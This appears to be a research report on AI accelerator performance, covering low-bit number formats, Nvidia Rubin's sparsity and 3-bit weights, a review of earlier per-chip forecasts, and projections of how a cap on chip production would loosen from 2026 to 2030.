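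Storing activations in fewer bits as well would allow faster arithmetic, but it reduces accuracy more. In *Few Bits, One Law*, a paper from Meta, Yi, Elgamal and colleagues (2026) adapted existing models to 2-bit weights, 4-bit activations and a 2-bit attention cache. The 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 fell from 70% to 60% average accuracy on eight tests, while an earlier method scored only 38%. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions lost about five points each, so the loss did not shrink with model size. However, Yi and colleagues reused the 3-billion-parameter settings for the largest model and expect tuning to help.

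This work is strong evidence that 2-bit methods are improving fast, but not that 2 bits are enough. It used models that others had already trained at high precision and did not include speed measurements.

### Rubin's 3-bit weights save memory, not arithmetic

Rubin brings storage below 4 bits to Nvidia's hardware. It can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values. A block of 512 weights shares one table, so the true cost is

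3 + (8 × 8)/512 = 3.125 bits per weight

The tensor core looks up each value and then multiplies in FP8, so the format leaves Rubin's peak FLOP/s unchanged. A model that uses it runs at the FP8 rate of 17.5 PFLOP/s instead of the dense NVFP4 rate of 35 PFLOP/s.

The 3-bit format can still make Rubin faster when few users share each pass through the model and memory speed is the limit. It requires reading 31% fewer bits than NVFP4, which could make Rubin up to 1.44 times as fast. With memory at 22 terabytes per second and arithmetic at peak rates, the 3-bit format would be faster if each weight were used for fewer than about 220 tokens per pass. Above about 450 tokens, NVFP4 would be twice as fast.

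Smaller weights also let a model fit on fewer accelerators, which would matter under a unit cap. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights alone would need about six Rubins in NVFP4 and about four in the 3-bit format.

The effect on accuracy is uncertain. The table's eight values can be chosen to match where a block's weights cluster, while FP4 values have fixed spacing. But 512 weights share each table, whereas NVFP4 uses a separate scale for every 16.

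### Rubin's sparsity

Rubin's sparse rating of 50 PFLOP/s in NVFP4 depends on setting half of certain activations to zero. The hardware keeps two values in each group of four, so 0.9, −0.1, 0.05, 0.4 might become 0.9, 0, 0, 0.4. While the model is running, Rubin determines which activations to drop, whereas Nvidia's earlier sparsity removed weights.

In attention, Rubin first calculates in full the scores for how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. It then keeps two of every four scores and uses only those in the later steps, which Nvidia says run about twice as fast as a result. The same method works in other layers.

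In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues noted that Nvidia had published no accuracy data, and doubted that half the attention scores could be discarded without losing accuracy. Nvidia has since presented accuracy data at the Hot Chips 2026 conference. According to ServeTheHome, its slides showed sparse NVFP4 scoring close to dense NVFP4 on several benchmarks, and Nvidia said most models needed no changes or further training. Nvidia also showed two nearly identical images, one made in dense BF16 and the other in sparse NVFP4, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked example.

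Nvidia ran these tests itself, and the feature is off by default. Nvidia does not count the feature in its training rating. It rates a 100-megawatt Rubin data center at 2 × 10²¹ NVFP4 operations per second for inference and 1.4 × 10²¹ for training, the same ratio as between Rubin's sparse and dense ratings. The dense rating is therefore the safer measure of what Rubin can do for any given model.

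### Is 4 bits a floor?

The case for a floor at about 4 bits has four premises:

1. A number needs at least one bit, so 4-bit arithmetic can be halved only twice.
2. Arithmetic gets faster only when both numbers in a multiplication get shorter. Short weights alone save memory.
3. Shorter numbers lose information, which developers have to make up for with larger models or more data. Below 4 bits, that extra work would cost more than the faster arithmetic saves.
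4. Some of the work has to stay at higher precision. If 2-bit arithmetic doubled Rubin's 4-bit speed and 15% of the work stayed in FP8, training would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

The limit of one bit is certain, but the need to shorten both weights and activations comes from current GPUs, which generally multiply numbers of equal precision. A chip designed for three-valued weights could use adders instead of multipliers, even if the activations had 8 bits. But new hardware formats are expensive and take years to develop, and Rubin has no arithmetic shorter than 4 bits.

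The claim that the drawbacks of going below 4 bits would outweigh the savings is the least certain, because similar claims have been wrong before. Less than a year after Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7–8 bits, Nvidia had trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Much of this progress came from better methods. Castro and colleagues compared their method of training in FP4 with earlier ones on a 30-million-parameter model. After the longest runs, the earlier methods gave losses of 4.8 to 6.6, while theirs gave 3.2. Someone who had tested only the earlier methods would have concluded that 4-bit training didn't work, and tests of 2-bit training with today's methods could be misleading in the same way.

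However, success at 4 bits does not refute Kumar's separate warning about going below 4. Going from 4 bits to 2 is also harsher than going from 8 to 4, because it leaves only four possible values instead of 16. And 4-bit training still relies on keeping a minority of layers at higher precision, despite two years of work on eliminating these exceptions.

Training arithmetic will therefore probably not go below 4 bits before 2030, though more because of hardware lead times and a lack of evidence that fewer bits would work than because of any known law. Inference could go lower sooner, since adapting a finished model to fewer bits takes far less computing than training it. The strongest evidence against a 4-bit floor for training would be a model successfully trained from scratch with 2-bit weights and activations on at least a trillion tokens, because the failures at 4 bits appeared only after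 hundreds of billions.

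## How well have earlier forecasts of per-chip growth held up?

Forecasts of compute per accelerator have a mixed record. Two warnings, from 2011 and 2022, identified real limits but missed most of the ways around them. Two forecasts from 2025 overestimated Rubin's 16-bit speed, although Rubin was faster than expected in shorter number formats.

### The 2011 warning about power

In 2011, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that power would limit the growth of computing performance within a decade. Supply voltage had nearly stopped falling, so each new manufacturing process saved less energy than before. Chipmakers had responded by replacing one fast processor with several simpler ones on the same chip, because simpler processors use less power relative to their speed. By the committee's figures, Intel's Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as the older i486 if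 both were made in the same technology, but would use 23 times as much power.

The committee thought this remedy would also reach a limit. Simpler processors could cut the energy per instruction by at most a factor of about 10, because beyond that point performance would fall faster than energy use. New kinds of transistor would probably need at least a decade to reach volume production.

Power did become a major constraint, but the peak inference speed of Nvidia's GPUs still grew about five hundredfold between 2012 and 2022, mostly through shorter number formats and matrix-multiplication instructions.

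Both are forms of specialization, which the committee had recommended. It cited data in which chips designed for a single application were roughly a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors. Such a chip typically cost $20–50 million to design, and the committee thought few markets were large enough to justify that, but the AI market later became large enough.

### A ceiling for GPUs

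In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast both when growth would end and how fast GPUs would be by then. The model starts with a formula for a GPU's 32-bit speed, based on its number of cores (general arithmetic units) and the size of its transistors:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

According to a formula Epoch AI fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, doubling the number of cores makes a GPU about 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the GPUs' speeds on a logarithmic scale.

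The model then extends the historical trends in both variables until they reach a limit. In the model, transistors stop shrinking at between about 0.7 nm (close to the size of a silicon atom) and 3 nm. After that, designers can still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores can't get smaller without losing performance. The median dates for these two limits are 2030 and 2033. Epoch AI concluded that growth would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32.

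NVIDIA rates Rubin at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in FP32, just inside that range. Wccftech also lists 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication, which presumably relies on the tensor cores that the model excludes. It is too early to test the ceiling with either figure, because growth could continue until 2035 and reach nearly eight times Rubin's general FP32 speed.

The formula itself is fairly accurate for Rubin. If each of Rubin's 224 arithmetic blocks has 128 cores, as in Blackwell, the formula gives 0.94 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a 3 nm process, 28% below the real figure.

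The model's growth rate has done worse. Before the limits take effect, it has the speed of top GPUs doubling every 2.69 years, or growing 2.8-fold in the roughly four years between the H100 and Rubin. The actual gains depended on the format:

| Format, dense | H100 (PFLOP/s) | Rubin (PFLOP/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general circuits | 0.067 | 0.13 | 1.9× |
| BF16 | 0.99 | 4 | 4.0× |
| FP8 | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8× |
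| Fastest on each chip (FP8, then NVFP4) | 1.98 | 35 | 18× |

FP32 speed grew more slowly than the model's trend, while speed in the formats that AI developers use grew much faster. The model could not have predicted those faster gains because neither of its variables describes how many bits each number uses, and Epoch AI had excluded tensor cores from the speeds it fitted.

The model's final phase of growth also requires the number of transistors per core to fall to around a million, but Nvidia has been using many of its new transistors for tensor cores. Rubin has about 12 million transistors per core, again assuming 128 cores per block. That is at the top of the 2.6 million to 12 million range Epoch AI found for GPUs used in large machine-learning experiments.

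Process size is a poor guide to how much further transistors can shrink. Epoch AI acknowledged that process names are not real measurements, but found that they had closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor. The median limit on process size in its model is 1.5 nm. TSMC's A14, a "1.4 nm" process planned for 2028, would be below that limit, although the gates in leading chips are still 10–20 nm long.

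Epoch AI also expected larger dies to add little performance. It cited Pollack's rule, which says that performance grows with the square root of area, and argued that even a tenfold increase in area would raise performance only 3.2-fold. But Pollack's rule describes a single processor. The National Research Council had pointed out that doubling the area by adding processors should double performance on work that can run in parallel. Blackwell roughly doubled performance this way by adding a second die.

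Epoch AI also argued that larger GPUs do not provide more performance per dollar. That is a good reason to ignore GPU size when forecasting how much compute a given budget will buy, but not when forecasting compute under a cap on the number of GPUs.

The ceiling also depends on the choice of data. The model gives a higher ceiling, 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, when it uses the trend for the median GPU instead of the top ones. Epoch AI trusts this version less, since both kinds of GPU should face the same physical limits.

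### AI 2027's forecast for Rubin

Dean (2025) expected Nvidia's Rubin to reach 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, 2.4 times the B200's speed. This forecast appeared in *Compute Forecast*, a hardware supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025.

Dean's forecast is a dense rating, since Dean compares it with the H100's 10¹⁵, which is also dense. It refers to the standard Rubin, since Dean calls the product R200 and assumes only 1.2 times the B200's die area, far too little for the four-die Rubin Ultra. Nvidia rates Rubin at 4 × 10¹⁵ in both FP16 and BF16, so the forecast was 50% too high.

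Dean broke the expected gain into three factors, which can be compared with Rubin's gain over GB200:

| Source of the gain | Dean's forecast | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 1.2× | About 1× |
| Process (transistors per mm²) | 1.7× | 1.6× |
| Other improvements | 1.1× | About 1× |
| Product | 2.2× | 1.6× |

Dean's factors multiply to slightly less than the stated 2.4×. The forecast for the process was nearly right, and the largest error was in die area. Blackwell's two dies were already close to the reticle limit, so Nvidia could not have made them 1.2 times as large.

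Dean meant to extend Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35× a year but applied it to performance per unit of die area, whereas Epoch AI's trend of about that size is for whole accelerators. Dean then added growth in die area, which gave a forecast of a sixfold gain over the H100 in three years, or 1.8× a year. Rubin's gain was fourfold, which is 1.6× a year over the same three years, or 1.4× a year over the four years between the H100 and Rubin launches.

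Rubin beat Dean's forecast by another measure, total processing performance, which Dean uses in *Compute Forecast* to count H100-equivalents. The forecast corresponds to a score of 96,000. Rubin scores 64,000 in BF16, a third less, but 140,000 in FP8, 46% more.

The forecast for the world's total compute has held up better. Dean expected annual production to rise from 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024 to 25 million in 2026, or about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, also found compute growth mostly on pace, though it came out before Rubin shipped.

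A forecast of total compute can be accurate even if it is wrong about individual accelerators, because companies can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, unless the number of chips is capped.

### Starting from transistor density

Another 2025 forecast was based on Rubin's manufacturing process. Increasing transistor density from about 130 million to 180 million per mm² would fit 1.4 times as much circuitry in the same area, and better energy efficiency might allow a clock 1.4 times as fast. Together, these would roughly double BF16 performance.

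The real gain was 1.6×, so this forecast was 25% too high, half of Dean's error. Its density estimate was close. Rubin has 1.5 times as many arithmetic blocks as GB200 if GB200 has 148, or 1.4 times as many if it has 160, the number SemiAnalysis uses. But the BF16 ratings imply that the clock became only 6–14% faster, not the predicted 40%.

The same forecast correctly predicted that BF16 would improve much less than FP8, because 16-bit circuits need more transistors. This was easier to predict because Nvidia had already announced a 3.3-fold gain in FP8. The final FP8 gain was 3.5-fold.

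### Accelerators that peak FLOP/s describes poorly

Extrapolating peak FLOP/s works best when each new accelerator resembles the last. Some researchers who track compute argue that successive accelerators are becoming less alike, and that forecasters should model each type of chip separately, based on what limits it.

One reason is that peak ratings leave out improvements in memory, networking and software. In CoreWeave's test, for example, Rubin's estimated gain over GB200 in tokens per accelerator was twice as large at high speeds as at low ones, a difference no one could have predicted from a single peak rating.

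Accelerator designs are also diverging. NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq 3 LPX processors to work alongside Rubin. These processors keep a model's weights in on-die SRAM rather than HBM, so trends in HBM bandwidth don't apply to them. Other companies are building chips that do arithmetic inside the memory or have a single model wired into the silicon. A breakthrough in any of these designs could cause a jump in performance that forecasts based on GPU ratings would miss.

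Chip design may get faster too. Bill Dally said in 2026 that adapting Nvidia's library of standard cells to a new process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. Faster design could shorten the time between generations and make specialized chips cheaper to develop, though it doesn't make any particular chip faster.

Nvidia has started to play down peak speed. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, it presented tokens per watt, response time and reliability as more important than raw FLOP/s, and gave its headline ratings for a 100-megawatt data center. ServeTheHome suggests this may be partly to distinguish Nvidia from AMD. Nvidia sells complete data-center systems, so it benefits when customers compare systems instead of chips.

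The case for separate models is stronger for the 2030s than for the next few years. GPU-like designs will probably still dominate in 2028, so extending their trends may not cause large errors before then. Separate models would also not give regulators the common measure they need for a rule that covers every type of chip.

### What the forecasters held fixed

Each of the three main forecasts treated something as fixed that designers were able to change:

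| Forecast | Held fixed | What designers changed |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 2011 | Mainly general-purpose processors | Specialized circuits, shorter number formats |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit arithmetic on general circuits, size of the accelerator | Tensor cores, shorter number formats, a second die |
| Dean, 2025 | 16-bit arithmetic | Faster FP8 and FP4 |

Epoch AI's and Dean's growth forecasts were too high for the format they covered and too low for the fastest format on the chip. The likely reason is that designers use their limited transistors for the formats customers want, which had already slowed growth in FP32 performance.

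This pattern rests on only four forecasts, and three of them are tested here mainly against the same accelerator, Rubin. The two from 2025 are not independent, since Dean used Epoch AI's trend and the density forecast responded to Dean's scenario. All the hardware comes from Nvidia, and other companies may have made different choices.

The industry got around earlier limits, but it may not do so again. The largest gains that the slowdown forecasts missed came from tensor cores and shorter number formats, and neither can contribute as much again.

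## How fast would a fixed cap on the number of chips loosen between 2026 and 2030?

If governments limited production to one million accelerators a year, starting with Rubin, the dense BF16 compute in each year's output would probably grow about 3.3-fold between 2026 and 2030. That is close to the historical rate of 36% a year. But the plausible range is wide, from 1.2-fold to 6.5-fold, mainly because it is unclear how many dies companies will put into each accelerator.

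### The starting point

A million Rubins would provide 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in dense BF16 and 35 × 10²¹ in dense NVFP4. The projection assumes that every accelerator made under the cap is the most powerful one available. Companies also sell many smaller chips now, but a cap on units would give them little reason to continue.

A worldwide cap of one million chips a year would be a deep cut. Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, according to a company disclosure cited on Epoch AI's *Methodology* page. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, which would use the whole world's allowance for two years.

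Extending the two published growth rates over four years gives:

1.36⁴ ≈ 3.4

1.6⁴ ≈ 6.6

The best accelerator of 2030 would then do about 14 or 26 PFLOP/s in dense BF16, compared with Rubin's 4. Whether either figure is realistic depends on where the growth would come from.

### Building a 2030 accelerator from the limits

The projection multiplies the gains since Rubin in each factor:

BF16 gain = density × (compute dies / 2) × clock and design

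Shorter number formats add a further factor, which applies only to the shortest format in which models still work well.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.2× | 1.45× | 1.55× | Roadmap, plus an assumption about A12 |
| Compute dies per accelerator | 2 | 4 | 10 | Measurement (2), assumption (4), roadmap (10) |
| Clock and design | 1.0× | 1.15× | 1.3× | Assumption, guided by measurements |
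| Fewer bits per number | 1× | 1× | 2× | Assumption |

**Density.** The low case assumes that the best accelerators of 2030 still use A16, which would happen if A12, planned by TSMC for 2029, took more than about a year to reach products. The middle case assumes that they use A12 and that its undisclosed density gain over A16 is 1.2×. The high case raises that gain to 1.3×. Some forecasters expect density to grow by 10–20% a year, which would give 1.5× to 2.1× by 2030, but only the bottom of that range fits TSMC's plans.

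**Dies.** The low case assumes that Nvidia still uses two compute dies per accelerator in 2030, as in Rubin. Recent setbacks make that believable. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap for the delayed Kyber rack after customers objected, which left it without a proven way to build Rubin Ultra systems larger than its current rack.

The middle case assumes that Nvidia succeeds with four dies on a second attempt. TSMC's 2028 package would have plenty of room for them, and Nvidia has a competitive reason to try, since Tom's Hardware expects a two-die Rubin Ultra to compare poorly with AMD's MI500 series. The high case assumes that about ten dies fill TSMC's 14-reticle package.

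**Clock and design.** BF16 performance per transistor hardly changed between GB200 and Rubin, and the low case assumes it stays the same. The middle case assumes a 10% gain in usable area from moving memory circuits off the compute dies, plus a 5% faster clock. The high case assumes a larger redesign. Ibarra and colleagues describe Rubin as a fairly small step from Blackwell but Feynman, due in 2028, as a completely new architecture, so past gains may not predict this factor well.

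The low and middle cases assume that chips keep using 4-bit arithmetic. The high case assumes that 2-bit arithmetic becomes good enough for inference and runs twice as fast as 4-bit. The projection uses only dense ratings. Counting Rubin's sparsity would raise the starting point from 35 to 50 PFLOP/s but would not by itself add to growth after 2026.

Before any check on heat, the BF16 gains are:

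Low: 1.2 × 1 × 1.0 = 1.2

Middle: 1.45 × 2 × 1.15 ≈ 3.3

High: 1.55 × 5 × 1.3 ≈ 10.1

### Could anyone power and cool it?

Ten Rubin dies at the higher power setting would draw 11.5 kilowatts, about twice the 5.3 kilowatts of heat that TSMC removed in the best published cooling test.

Better transistors would help. The high-case accelerator would do 10.1 times as much work as a Rubin, so with A12's full claimed energy savings of 2.3 times, it would use

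2.3 kW × 10.1 / 2.3 ≈ 10.1 kW

That is still nearly twice the heat removed in the test, so the accelerator would have to run more slowly. At a fixed voltage, cutting power to 5.3 kilowatts would reduce the gain from 10.1× to 5.3×. If the voltage could fall in proportion to the clock speed, the chip could keep 81% of its speed, for a gain of 8.1×.

The voltage probably can't fall that far. Cutting today's 0.7 volts by 19% would give 0.57, below even the industry roadmap's 0.6 volts for 2037. TSMC's claimed savings may also already include the effect of a lower voltage. But NVIDIA says that its power-management software lets operators fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget with minimal effect on performance. Some of that gain comes from using otherwise idle capacity, but it suggests that GPUs can run on considerably less power without losing much speed. The high case therefore uses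 6.5×, roughly midway between the two results.

The 5.3-kilowatt figure is the most heat anyone has publicly reported removing from one such package, not a physical limit. TSMC's test package was much smaller than a ten-die package. Spread over 8,000 mm² of compute dies, 5.3 kilowatts is 0.66 watts per mm², less than half of Rubin's maximum. A large enough cold plate could therefore in principle remove 10 kilowatts.

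Delivering the power might be harder. Supplying 10 kilowatts at 0.7 volts takes more than 14,000 amperes. Memory also needs more power as it gets faster. Samsung expects the next version of HBM to use 86% more power than the HBM3E in Blackwell, according to Ahmad and colleagues. A company that solved these problems could get the full 10.1× and build an accelerator with 40 PFLOP/s in BF16, but TSMC projects package power of only 4.1 kilowatts in 2029.

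The middle case would stay within 4.1 kilowatts if BF16 performance per watt improved 1.9-fold in four years. From the H100 to Rubin, it improved only 1.2- to 1.6-fold. Pilz and colleagues found faster improvement in leading AI supercomputers, by a factor of 1.34 a year, or 3.2 over four years, but their data end before Rubin. If performance per watt improved 1.5-fold, the middle-case accelerator would need 5.1 kilowatts. That is just within the range TSMC has tested, but an ordinary cold plate probably could not cool it.

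The accelerator in the low case would be easy to cool. Even with no improvement in efficiency, it would draw about 2.8 kilowatts, and TSMC removed up to 3.0 kilowatts of heat with a cold plate and no lid.

### Results by measure

The table shows the best accelerator of 2030 in each case, after the reduction for heat. All ratings are dense.

| Measure | Rubin, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
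| BF16 per accelerator (PFLOP/s) | 4 | 4.8 (1.2×) | 13 (3.3×) | 26 (6.5×) |
| Lowest usable format per accelerator (PFLOP/s) | 35 | 42 (1.2×) | 117 (3.3×) | 455 (13×) |
| BF16 per mm² of compute die (TFLOP/s) | 2.5 | 3.0 (1.2×) | 4.2 (1.7×) | 3.3 (1.3×) |

As average growth factors per year, the same gains are:

| Measure | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 per accelerator | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.60 |
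| Lowest usable format per accelerator | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| BF16 per mm² of compute die | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.07 |

Compute per accelerator can grow much faster than compute per mm² because adding dies increases both performance and area. In the middle case, doubling the number of dies provides more than half of the growth in BF16 per accelerator, on a logarithmic scale, and none of the growth per mm². The rest comes from density, clock speed and design, which together add 14% a year. From GB200 to Rubin, BF16 per mm² grew by 26–31% a year.

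The high case has less compute per mm² than the middle case because its ten dies have to run slowly to stay cool. Buyers would pay for five times as much silicon as a Rubin contains to get 6.5 times its performance. They might accept that under a cap on the number of chips, but would be unlikely to in an open market where wafers were scarce.

The middle and high cases match the two historical rates almost exactly, but this is largely a coincidence. Past growth came from new kinds of arithmetic circuits, denser transistors and larger packages, whereas most of the projected growth has to come from larger packages.

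The annual averages also hide jumps. If Rubin Ultra has two dies, compute per accelerator will barely rise in 2027, but it could more than double in 2028 if Feynman has four. A regulator could easily conclude from the first year of a cap that growth had stopped.

All of these figures are peak ratings, and limited memory bandwidth could keep a ten-die package well below its peak.

### The number of dies matters most

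Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their middle values, changes the 2030 gain in BF16 per accelerator as follows:

| Input changed | With the low value | With the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies per accelerator | 1.7× | 8.3× before the heat limit, 5–7× after it |
| Clock and design | 2.9× | 3.8× |
| Transistor density | 2.8× | 3.6× |

Even large errors about density make little difference to the 2030 estimate. If A12 turned out no denser than A16, the middle case would lose about a sixth of its compute, while staying at two dies would halve that compute. Packaging yields and cooling tests are therefore more useful than new process nodes for forecasting how a unit cap will loosen.

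Halving the number of bits from 4 to 2 would double performance in the lowest usable format and leave BF16 performance unchanged. This change matters more than density or design, but only for work that can use 2-bit arithmetic.

The definition of a unit matters just as much. A cap of two million *compute dies* a year would initially allow the same compute as a cap of one million accelerators, but compute added per year would grow only 1.7-fold by 2030 in the middle case. A regulator could reasonably treat one Rubin as two accelerators, because Nvidia has counted both ways and Rubin's two dies can apparently operate independently, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*.

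### Compute added each year and the installed stock

A cap on production limits the compute added each year. The installed stock, meaning all the compute that owners already have, changes more slowly.

Epoch AI measures the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents based on dense 8-bit operations, so a million Rubins count as 8.8 million. It estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Compute capacity has since grown about 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests roughly 52 million at the end of 2026.

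Suppose the cap took effect at the start of 2027, 8-bit performance grew as fast as BF16, and owners retired nothing. In the middle case, the stock at the end of 2030 would be

52 + 8.8 × (1.35 + 1.83 + 2.47 + 3.34) ≈ 131 million H100-equivalents

Compute added per year would be 3.3 times what a million Rubins add, but the stock of compute would be only 2.5 times as large as when the cap began (1.8 times in the low case and 3.5 times in the high case). With no cap, four more years of growth at 2.6-fold a year would make the stock 46 times as large.

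The stock of compute would grow faster over time. In the middle case, new accelerators would add 23% to it in 2027 and 29% in 2030, as older chips made up a smaller share of the total. If compute added per year kept growing by 35%, the stock's growth rate would eventually approach 35%.

A slow-growing world stock of AI compute would not necessarily hold back the leading AI companies, because other organizations use much of it, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world stock. Under a cap, a company like OpenAI could keep growing for a while by outbidding others for new accelerators and renting existing ones.

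### How a cap could speed up growth per accelerator

A cap on the number of chips would probably change how fast compute per accelerator grows, because it would change which accelerators are worth making. The projection so far assumes that this growth stays the same.

A cap would first cause a sudden shift in the mix of products toward more powerful chips. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents each (2 million H100-equivalents across 800,000 chips). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 325,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024, each equal to only 0.15 H100s. Replacing an average TPU with a Rubin would raise compute per unit 3.5-fold, and replacing an H20 would raise it 59-fold. The projection starts with a million Rubins, so it doesn't count this jump as growth. A forecast that started from the average chip sold today would have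 to add it.

The cap would also make larger packages more attractive, because accelerators would be scarce but wafers might not be. In about a year of sales up to October 2025, Nvidia shipped 3 million Blackwells, which contained 6 million compute dies. A million four-die accelerators a year would need 4 million good dies, and a million ten-die accelerators would need 10 million. If each part attached correctly 99% of the time, the ten-die accelerators would need 13.5 million, a little more than twice the number in those Blackwells.

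Buyers could afford more expensive accelerators. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin costs $3.57 an hour, so a million would cost about $31 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If several companies were bidding for a million units, prices would rise far above the cost of production, and each buyer would be willing to pay extra for more dies and better cooling.

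A cap that counted TSMC's planned wafer-sized SoW-X as one accelerator could allow more growth than even the high case in the table. If compute dies covered two-thirds of the SoW-X, as in the 14-reticle package, it would hold about 14 times as much compute silicon as a Rubin. At the middle case's performance per mm², it would equal about 24 Rubins in BF16, and it would need roughly 24 kilowatts even with TSMC's full claimed energy savings.

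### How a cap could slow growth

A cap could also reduce research funding. Some forecasters argue that each further gain in hardware efficiency takes exponentially more research spending, which chip sales largely pay for. If sales stopped growing, research budgets would stop growing too, and efficiency gains could fall to nearly zero.

Others think this is too pessimistic. Price-performance has kept improving for decades, though the methods behind it changed and were hard to predict. Research funded by the AI boom will take years to reach products, so its benefits could continue into the 2030s even if spending levels off. Makers of phones and other devices also need better transistors and could pay for some of the research.

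Economic research gives some support to the pessimists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, or density growth per researcher, had fallen by about 6.8% a year.

In their model, the growth rate of density equals research effort times research productivity, which allows a rough estimate. If effort stayed constant and productivity kept falling by 6.8% a year, the growth rate would fall by a quarter in four years and by half in ten. The density gain from 2026 to 2030 in the middle case would shrink from 1.45× to about 1.40×. If a cap also immediately halved research effort, the gain would be only about 1.18×.

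Even these reductions probably come too early, because TSMC has been developing A16 and A12 for years and lower spending from 2027 would mostly affect later processes. A cap might also reduce revenue by less than it reduces unit sales. Nvidia could keep much of its income if buyers bid up prices, and TSMC could keep selling wafers if buyers wanted ten-die accelerators.

Before 2030, a cap on the number of chips would probably do more to speed up growth in compute per accelerator than to slow it. A density gain of 1.40× instead of 1.45× would lower the middle case from 3.3× to 3.2×, while a move from four dies to ten would raise it to between 5× and 7×. The balance could shift in the 2030s, because packages will eventually reach the size of a wafer, while any loss of research would continue to slow density gains.
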